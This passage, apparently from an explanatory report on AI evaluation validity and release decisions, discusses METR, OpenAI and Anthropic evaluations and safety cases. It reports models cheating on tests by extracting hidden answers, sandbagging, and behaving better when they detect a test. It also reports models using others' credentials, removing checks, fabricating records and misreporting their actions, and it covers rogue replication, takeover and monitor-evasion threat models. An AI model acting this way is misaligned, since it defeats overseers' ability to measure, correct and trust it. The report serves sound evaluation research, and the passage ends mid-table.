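A manager who approves the release after reading "1 in 124" is making several inferences. One is that the score measures the ability to break into networks, as the evaluators defined it. The test has construct validity if this is true. Evaluators can check this by ranking several older models by their scores on the test. The models that do best should also do best on other intrusion tests. If the ranking instead matches how well the models keep track of long documents, the test is probably measuring memory.

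The manager also infers that the test networks represent the networks in the claim. Evaluators can check this by changing the mix of test networks and seeing how much the score changes. When METR (2026) updated its pool of software tasks in January, it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, so it accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating. This showed METR the importance of defining the distribution of tasks first.

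Results on simulated networks may not transfer to real use, even if the sample of networks is perfect. Evaluators can check this by repeating part of the test under real conditions, for instance on an office network whose owner has agreed to a supervised attack, or by comparing scores with records of actual work.

Such records now exist for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data of this kind with METR's time horizons. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks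 were 41 times as long as the Google estimate and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference, a factor of three or four remains. Differences between the benchmark tasks and real work probably explain some of it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of these differences, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, and little need to save resources, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, because success on OpenAI's real tasks has also been rising, although Naam finds that it rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend implies. The benchmark is a better guide to the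 direction of progress than to the level.

Finally, the manager infers that a low score means little harm after release. To check this prediction, evaluators have to write down a forecast, such as the number of intrusions in which investigators will find traces of the model, and compare it with what happens. The result comes too late for that model's release decision, which has to rely on how well similar tests predicted outcomes for earlier models. Outcomes can also be hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any study based on how long each task takes.

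### The review of 445 benchmarks

Researchers who build benchmarks often skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. The team tested the screening on 50 papers that people had labelled. Then 29 experts reviewed the 522 papers by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They answered 21 questions about each one, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors made.

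Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% drew their tasks only from datasets that were easy to get, and only 17% used any random sampling. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

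Bean and colleagues use the AIME, a mathematics exam, to show how convenient tasks can mislead. Students take the exam without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from those questions therefore can't predict how a model handles larger numbers, which language models find difficult. Benchmarks also often understate what a model can do. About a fifth of those reviewed required a particular output format, and a model that gets the format wrong can lose marks for a problem it has solved. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting separately and allowing retries. In a rule-out test, formatting errors matter more than the AIME problem because they make a model look safer than it is.

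The percentages are approximate. In a sample of 46 papers, each reviewed by two experts, the experts agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also covers academic benchmarks, most of which weren't designed for release decisions. It is good evidence of habits in the field that evaluators borrow their tests from, but it doesn't show how often a developer's own tests have the same faults.

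*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, by Kearns (2025), who also co-wrote the review, tries to identify the abilities behind a large collection of benchmark results. Social scientists do this with latent factor models, which explain many correlated scores by a few hidden traits. Applied to language models, these tend to produce one dominant trait that is just model size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists instead predict scores from size, but their methods ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some error.

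This combination fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better, for its complexity, than the latent factor model did, and it no longer produced the suspicious dominant trait. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the size-based method. A developer could use this approach to check whether a "reasoning" score adds any information beyond the model's size. It can't show that scores carry over to real use, because it only predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores.

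Kearns also hopes that, by the law of large numbers, averaging many flawed measurements of the same ability will give a good estimate. This works for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. If every benchmark has the same error, for example because the model recognises all of them as tests, averaging does not remove it.

### Seven ways a score can mislead

The direction of an error matters as much as its size. A pass on a rule-out test is, if anything, more convincing if the model had seen some of the tasks before, but it is very weak evidence if the model passed because its tools were broken. The table gives the usual direction of each error in a test of dangerous ability.

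| Problem | Sign | Check | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the model met the tasks or answers in training | Much better results on old public tasks than on new ones | Write new tasks, or change the details of old ones | Overstates ability |
| Broken tasks | Every model fails the same task, or the scorer rejects correct solutions | Have a person complete the task, and read the failed attempts | Usually understates ability, but a task that leaks its answer overstates it |
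| Saturation | The best models solve nearly everything | Add harder tasks | Hides how far the best models exceed the test |
| Cheating | A sudden success on a very hard task, or a model reading files it doesn't need | Read the records, and score the cheating in more than one way | Overstates ability if cheating counts as success, and may understate it if cheating counts as failure |
| Weak elicitation | Scores still rise with better tools or more compute | Let a second team try with its own scaffold | Understates ability |
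| Sandbagging | The model does worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of equal difficulty | Fine-tune the model on the task, and read its reasoning | Understates ability |
| Evaluation awareness | The model mentions a test in its reasoning | Change the clues and see whether behaviour changes | Either |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed a model's performance. The model may have memorised the original, or it may be sensitive to wording. Brand-new questions are a better check on contamination, provided they are as hard as the old ones.

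Saturation can make a result look more impressive but less certain. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people need for a task, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. This requires both tasks that the model fails and tasks it solves. When few hard tasks are left, the data barely constrain the crossing point. Understanding AI points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, although many people took the model's position on the chart as a sign of accelerating progress.

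Sandbagging is harder to find because a model that does it well leaves no sign except a low score. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might underperform to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct it to underperform. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worried about sandbagging when GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests. A small drop has more ordinary explanations, such as noise and refusals. To narrow down the explanations, evaluators could take a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and test it on harmless biology tasks of the same difficulty. If it did worse only on the dangerous tasks, sandbagging would become a more serious possibility.

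### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, one of METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating. METR was testing Sol on its suite of software tasks, where a model cheats if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

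METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each treatment assumes something about what would have happened if Sol hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed. This fairly measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but it could understate ability, since a model may cheat on a problem it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes that Sol would have succeeded, and credits it with hours of programming it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were the most informative ones. The resulting interval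 extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. The result depended heavily on which attempts METR recognised as cheating and how it scored them, and 270 hours was far outside the range its tasks can measure. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may have come from the test.

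How to score cheating also depends on the claim. Stealing the answer does not count as a success if the claim is that a model can't do long programming projects. But if the claim is about hacking, finding a way to extract hidden source code is some evidence of that ability, and an evaluator who marked it as a failure would miss a warning sign.

METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and Sol's scores on other benchmarks. That was reasonable for such a broad claim, because METR needed to exclude only an enormous jump in ability, which should have been visible in other results. But OpenAI had supplied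 those benchmark scores, so the conclusion depended partly on the developer. A narrower claim, such as that Sol's time horizon was below 40 hours, would have had much weaker support.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR has since tried to build tests that are harder for strong models to saturate. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks than the original suite and more open-ended ones. Abilities on some tasks were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,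 its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both additions make measurement harder. METR has to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks, because paying someone to work for weeks or months just to time them is expensive. Errors in those estimates lead to errors in the time horizon. Open-ended tasks usually need human judges, who are slower than a scoring program and may disagree about what counts as useful.

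Evaluators can't avoid these problems by keeping to tasks that a program can score. Developers also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer, so models may improve faster on them than on the rest of the job. A developer that wants to claim its model can't automate research needs some evidence about the rest of the job, even if it is less precise.

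### Does evaluation awareness change behaviour?

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models get better at detecting tests with each generation. The clues can be small, such as synthetic data, obstacles that seem designed to provoke the model, and tools that give inconsistent answers. Even a simulation based on real conversations can be recognized as a test if its simulated tools contradict one another. An environment realistic enough for one model may look artificial to the next, so evaluators have to check realism again for each new model.

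Knowing how often a model recognises a test is not enough to correct its score. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript from the automated behavioural audits for evaluation awareness. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader can't tell from the 43% figure whether the model would behave better or worse in real use.

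A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described by Infobae, found that six models all did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

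The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded in 61% of attempts in which they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings. When they instead inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they took a genuine warning for an attack and succeeded 23% of the time. These figures are correlations. Harder test cases might have made the models both guess wrongly and fail, and Hsu and Arnesen say they matched test cases with real ones only approximately.

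To test whether a model's beliefs affect its behaviour, an evaluator has to change what the model believes and keep the task the same. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot, a situation built to tempt a model into misbehaving. One version added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With this line, the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

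Since only the line differed, it very probably caused the drop for Fable 5.2 in this environment. The line contained two pieces of information, that the model was in a test and that the test was about its behaviour, and either could have caused the drop. Evaluators could separate their effects with four versions of the prompt that mention the test, its purpose, both or neither. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the attempts without the line, in which case 34% is lower than the rate for a model that suspects nothing.

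peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a further comparison supports the worry. Across a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, a third as often as Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated anyway, and overall it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, a developer that relied on the honeypots would have concluded that the new model was much more honest when it had mainly become better at spotting honeypots.

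Believing that it is being graded can also lead a model to do seriously harmful things it would otherwise refuse to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed tasks that reward cheating. The model cheated on benchmarks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, they could get it to do these things. They had deliberately trained the model badly, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models would do the same.

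These experiments rule out a standard correction for evaluation awareness, such as assuming that real behaviour is 20% worse than test behaviour, because even the direction of the difference depends on the model and on what it thinks the grader wants. Evaluators have to run the prompt experiment on their own test and report how much the result changes. They can also compare the test result with what the model does when nobody has set up a test. OpenAI monitors its models during training and use for this reason, and gives auditing agents a lot of compute to search for failures. These audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user.

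### Does failure in a test ever show inability?

Barnett and Thiergart argued that a model's failure supports a conclusion about safety only if elicitation was adequate, and that nobody can currently show this for autonomous harm. Strictly, failing a test never proves that a model can't do something, because proof would mean excluding every prompt, tool and amount of further training that might have worked. But a developer with a cut-off of 4.8% needs only good reason to think that a dangerous ability is improbable, and evaluators have several ways to provide it.

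Evaluators can leave a margin for better elicitation. If the invented model completes none of its 124 intrusions, the upper bound on its success rate is 2.4%. An attacker with a better scaffold could double that rate and still be under the 5% limit. After two successes, the bound is already almost 5%, so any improvement could take the model over the limit. Evaluators can base the margin on how much outsiders improved earlier models after release. But the next improvement may be larger than any before it, and if a model is hiding its ability, those earlier gains don't indicate how much it is hiding.

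Trends give another reason to trust a score. A model with far more ability than its score suggests would often have to be far ahead of its predecessors too, and large jumps are uncommon. But they do happen, as when two models beat AISI's forecast for Zero Energy. Trend lines also come from the same kind of test as the score, so if each new generation held back a little more, the chart would show only slower progress.

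Evidence from different sources is more persuasive if the sources would be wrong in different ways. This is partly why Sol's scores on other benchmarks were useful to METR. If Sol had cheated on those benchmarks too, the scores would have been too high, and the conclusion that it was not far ahead would still hold. For claims about AI research, records of real work are better still. OpenAI's researchers have strong reasons to get as much as they can out of their agents, and in October those agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. That makes a hidden ability to do the whole job unlikely, unless the agents were also holding back at work. Nobody has such records for biological weapons or attacks on hospitals.

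Together, these replies can make a good case that a model is safe when the danger is human misuse. They are much weaker if the model deliberately hides its ability, because the same motive could lower its test scores, flatten the trend and limit its everyday work. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still largely applies in that case.

### When a test is valid enough

Every test has some errors, but a test is valid enough for a decision if its known errors, taken together, would not change the action. Validity therefore depends on the decision as well as the test. METR could accept not knowing whether Sol's time horizon was 11 or 71 hours because, given its other evidence, neither figure implied full automation of research. If a safety framework had required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, the same data would have been almost no help in deciding whether Sol needed them.

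Evaluators have to consider the errors together because several small ones can add up. In the invented example, the developer can release the model after a clean result only if the test catches at least about 83% of models that have crossed the threshold. The evaluators have assumed 90%, which already allows for imperfect elicitation. Suppose they then find two more problems. The scoring program misses files that leave the network in encrypted pieces, which they estimate would let through 5% of the dangerous models they would otherwise have caught. From experiments with the prompt, they estimate that another 5% would recognise the simulation and hold back enough to pass.

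Either problem alone would lower the detection rate to 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, which is still sufficient. If they are independent, both together lower it to

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81.2%.

The probability that a model with a clean result has crossed the threshold is then about 5.1%, just above the 4.8% cut-off, so the developer would still have to restrict the model. The evaluators can't easily make the simulation more realistic, but they can repair the scoring program and rescore the saved records of all 124 attempts. If the result is still clean, the probability falls to about 4.0%, and the developer can release the model without first settling exactly how much evaluation awareness matters.

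## From results to a recommendation

Someone has to argue from a test result, such as "the model solved this many tasks", to a recommendation, such as "release it" or "wait". That argument can fail even when every measurement is correct. METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example to follow from start to finish because METR wrote down nearly every step.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

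METR began with two threat models. One is that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causes a rapid jump in capabilities. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run without humans and keep people from shutting them down. METR regards both as precursors to AI taking control from human governments, and thinks that risk is probably low as long as models can do neither. It said it had not assessed misuse, the model's alignment, or sabotage inside AI companies.

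Both precursors could occur before a developer releases anything, so METR mainly wanted to know what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months. It claimed, roughly, that the models would reach neither precursor in that time unless progress departed sharply from its trend.

METR ran the model on 170 software tasks. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was on trend. At 80% reliability, its horizon was only about half an hour.

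METR then looked for ways in which it might be badly underestimating the model.

| Possible problem | METR's check | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks were broken or unfair | Removed seven of them | 3 h 28 min |
| METR had scored cheating too harshly | Counted successful cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both | Made both changes | About 5 h 15 min (interval 2 to 17.4 hours) |
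| The scaffold was poor | Tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 hour |

Compute was not the obstacle either, since the model gained little after the first 5 million of the 32 million tokens METR allowed per attempt. To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 records of the model's reasoning, some by hand and some with an AI monitor. The monitor flagged seven, all of them false alarms. METR called this evidence weak because the model could probably detect that it was being tested. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances about training.

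METR then projected the model's horizon forward to April 2026. It resampled its data many times, and from each sample estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a current horizon for this one. It extended each horizon at the matching growth rate, added 60 days of growth in case OpenAI had already had similar models in-house for a while, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. Other reasonable methods might give a higher bound, so METR rounded up to 20 hours.

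Finally, METR compared a 20-hour horizon with the threat models. A model at that level would still fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert programmer longer than 20 hours, and more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. METR thought this too unreliable to make researchers ten times as fast, because they would have to check and correct the model's code in detail, which probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, since the system would have to evade police and fraud investigators. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from on-trend OpenAI models over those six months was very low.

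### The weakest step

The measurement was fairly solid, because even the most generous treatment of broken tasks and cheating gave an interval that ended below 20 hours. The exclusion of trend-breaks is a bigger weakness, since a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could have made the projection useless. But METR stated that exclusion in the claim, so a decision-maker could add an estimate of how likely such a break was.

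The weakest step is the comparison with 20 hours, which is METR's forecast, rounded up, rather than a danger level. METR judged that this level of ability was not enough for either precursor and never specified what level would be. One good training run could use up the whole margin if a model becomes dangerous at 25 hours, but the margin is very comfortable if it takes 500. Readers can't tell from the report which is closer to the truth.

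METR had some reason for its judgement. Agents tend to do worse in real work than on benchmarks, and METR mentions some that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine. Naam's later analysis of records of real work at Google and OpenAI suggests the same. The argument about checking code is weaker, because it assumes that researchers will keep checking it. A company in a hurry may check less, which would remove the limit on speed and make the work riskier. About a year later, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that their best model made them around 12 times as productive. Such polls are unreliable, but they suggest that METR's margin may have been smaller than it looked.

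METR's later measurements don't settle whether the projection was right. In June 2026, two months after the projected date, its standard method gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, which is under the bound and so consistent with the projection. But the interval extended far above the bound, METR had changed its pool of tasks in the meantime, and the figure depended on how METR scored cheating.

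The episode shows that a robustness check done on one model may not hold for the next. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice of how to treat cheating moved the estimate by about an hour, and METR could reasonably say that it made no difference. Seven months later, the same choice moved Sol's estimate from 11 hours to more than 270.

### How a safety case joins different kinds of evidence

METR argued that the models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Once a model is capable enough, the developer needs a different argument, which usually has to combine evidence about the model's propensities and its safeguards. A safety case sets out this argument so that a reader can see which evidence supports each part.

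In September 2026, OpenAI described the material for a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises its guidelines for reinforcement learning, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The table arranges these guidelines as an argument that a training run will do no serious harm outside the company. The arrangement and the last column are illustrative, not OpenAI's.

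| Part of the argument | Evidence under the guidelines | How this part could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely attempts anything harmful | Training tasks cleaned of exploitable flaws, penalties for cheating, and limits on evaluation awareness that block a run | The model behaves well only when it suspects a test |
| An attempt wouldn't get out | Attacks on the sandbox by checkpoints from frontier training runs | A later checkpoint finds a hole that earlier ones missed |
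| Staff would stop an attempt in time | Live monitoring, alerts that pause the run automatically, and tamper-proof records | The monitor doesn't recognise the attempt |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 training episodes, that 1 in 100 attempts gets out of the sandbox, and that the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those escapes. If the three rates are independent, an unnoticed escape happens on average once in a million episodes, or ten times in a run of 10 million. Independence is doubtful, because the attempts that get out of the sandbox are probably the cleverest ones. If the monitor misses half of those, the expected number rises to 50. A safety case therefore has to include an argument about common causes of failure, as well as evidence for each rate.

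To address one such cause, OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's reasoning from the programs that grade the model during training. OpenAI's monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intent. If the graders could read it too, they might penalise those signs, and the model could learn to leave the bad intent out of its reasoning while still acting on it. The evidence of good alignment would then look stronger just as monitoring became weaker.

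The evidence also has to fit the stage of development. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Customers want a model that can use real tools on real computers, so after release, safety depends more on the model's alignment and the product's controls. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Since the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, even a perfect safety case built on them would not settle whether to release the model.

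### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

The argument relied on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that the framing of its questions could affect the answers. METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report to rely on.

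It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the launch of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and no one had publicly reported that it had automated one. An absence of reports is weak evidence in the first week after a release, but it gets stronger as more people use the model, because anyone who automated a field of research would have good reason to announce it.

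None of this evidence from use was available on the day of release. The weak argument did no harm this time, because the model could not automate research. But a company that thinks its survey worked will probably use it again, and staff might give much the same answers about a model that can. Reviewers should therefore judge the conclusion and the argument separately, as METR did. METR also recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier signs of progress.

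### Which results support which action

Evaluators can recommend more than a yes or a no.

| Action | Result that supports it |
|---|---|
| Release | A valid test puts the model below the threshold, or the safeguards that customers will actually meet withstand strong attacks |
| Staged access | The model has the dangerous ability, some users have a good reason to need it, and the developer can check who they are |
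| Added safeguards | The model has the ability, the present safeguards fail, and the developer knows how to repair them |
| More testing | The result is inconclusive or its validity is in doubt, and an affordable test could change the action |
| Delay | The problem is in the model itself, or the necessary safeguards don't exist yet |

More testing is the easiest of these options to recommend and often the least useful. In the invented example, evaluators would have recommended a restriction whatever the result of the cheaper test, so running it would only have wasted time. Before they ask for another test, evaluators should be able to describe a result that would change their recommendation.

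OpenAI chose staged access for the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Restricting them makes sense because they can help attackers break into systems, but withholding them from everyone would also have kept defenders from using them to find the holes first.

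With staged access, the developer has to show that the public can't get at the restricted abilities and that the selected users won't misuse or leak them, rather than that the model can't hack. The capability test supports neither claim. Testing the first means attacking the public version as launched, which AISI could not properly do for GPT-5.5. The second depends on vetting and account security, which most AI evaluators know little about.

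OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* gives the reasons, quoting a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

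Neither staged access nor another classifier would have helped much. Vetted customers would see the same behaviour as everyone else, and a classifier that blocks hacking requests does nothing when the request is harmless but the model goes beyond it. Users would normally notice a model exceeding its instructions, but they can't do this well if it misreports its actions. That left retraining, and OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. The decision also had fairly little downside, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale.

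The published evidence is thin, however. The new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't show that the older model was good enough, and AISI had found that the older model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the halt but pointed out that the information OpenAI had released did not indicate how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. OpenAI should therefore test the successor on situations left out of the retraining.

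### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay, but news reports disagreed about what it had delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a delay to the model's release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI, reported a delay to its training.

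The announcement was an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes. The passages that reporters quote from it describe three separate decisions:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet at the standard it thinks more capable models require.
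- It limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, distinguishes the release pause from the training delay. Only the training delay was not a response to a particular risk. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. The release pause is a clear example of a delay caused by inadequate safeguards, because Anthropic compared its classifiers with a standard and found that they fell short.

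Test results led to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they could not have led to Anthropic's training delay, because the model Anthropic planned to train did not exist yet. It was still reasonable for Anthropic to secure its internal systems before training the model, because a trained model can be stolen and the company had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in those systems.

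Anthropic's delay of its next model lacks a decision rule. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. Nobody outside the company can tell in advance what would satisfy it. Anthropic could have set a condition that others could check, for instance that a team of outside attackers fails to reach a dummy copy of the model after a month of trying.

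Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, adds that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. But it also points out that in its stock market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic very probably did postpone something. METR's staff inside the company may be able to confirm the new start date, if Anthropic lets them publish it.

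### Separating the finding from the decision

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A chief executive has to consider competitors' progress, but an evaluator estimating how often a model completes an intrusion should not, because that progress has no effect on the model's success rate.

Established risk management uses the same division. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria chosen beforehand to decide whether to accept the risk. If evaluators soften a finding because a delay would be expensive, and management then also considers the expense, the cost is counted twice without anyone being able to see it.

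On paper, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends and management decides. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. A competitor's release can be a legitimate reason to release a model, but it belongs in management's explanation of the decision, not in the description of the test. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI openly cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry.

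Evaluators can't keep value judgements entirely out of their work. The evaluators in the invented example made one when they decided that stealing an appointment list counts the same as stealing ten thousand patient records. But they put it in writing before they had any results, and management could have objected. Evaluators should report both the finding and the action that the agreed rule requires, because management could interpret numbers alone however it liked. If management does something else, it should record its reasons and leave the finding unchanged.

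### What a recommendation contains

Someone who reads a recommendation six months later, without having attended the meetings, should be able to tell whether it still applies. The recommendation should therefore include the claim, the test conditions, the result, the assumptions, any dissent, an expiry date, and a list of changes that require a new test.

Conditions can change even during a short evaluation. METR had about two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On the eighth day, OpenAI told METR which checkpoint was final, and the next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results. METR collected its main results again and had a preliminary report ready two days after the warning. A recommendation that gave only the model's name could have mixed results from before and after the warning.

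Reporting dissent matters because a report that sounds unanimous can hide a close decision. When METR wrote that *most* of its team accepted its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, readers could tell that some did not. METR's forecast for OpenAI shows why an expiry date matters. It covered only six months, so METR's argument would not have supported relying on it in the seventh.

### The recommendation for the invented model

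In the invented example, the coding model completes 2 of its 124 simulated intrusions. Suppose that, this time, the validity checks find no serious faults, so the evaluators can keep the 90% detection rate they assumed at the start. The agreed rule allows at most two successes, so the model passes. After a pass, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 2.8%, which is below the 4.8% cut-off, so the rule requires release. The evaluators write the following recommendation, in which every detail is invented.

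| Part | What the evaluators write |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Release the tested checkpoint with its autonomous coding tools |
| Claim | With its safeguards off, the model completes a simulated network intrusion in fewer than 5% of attempts |
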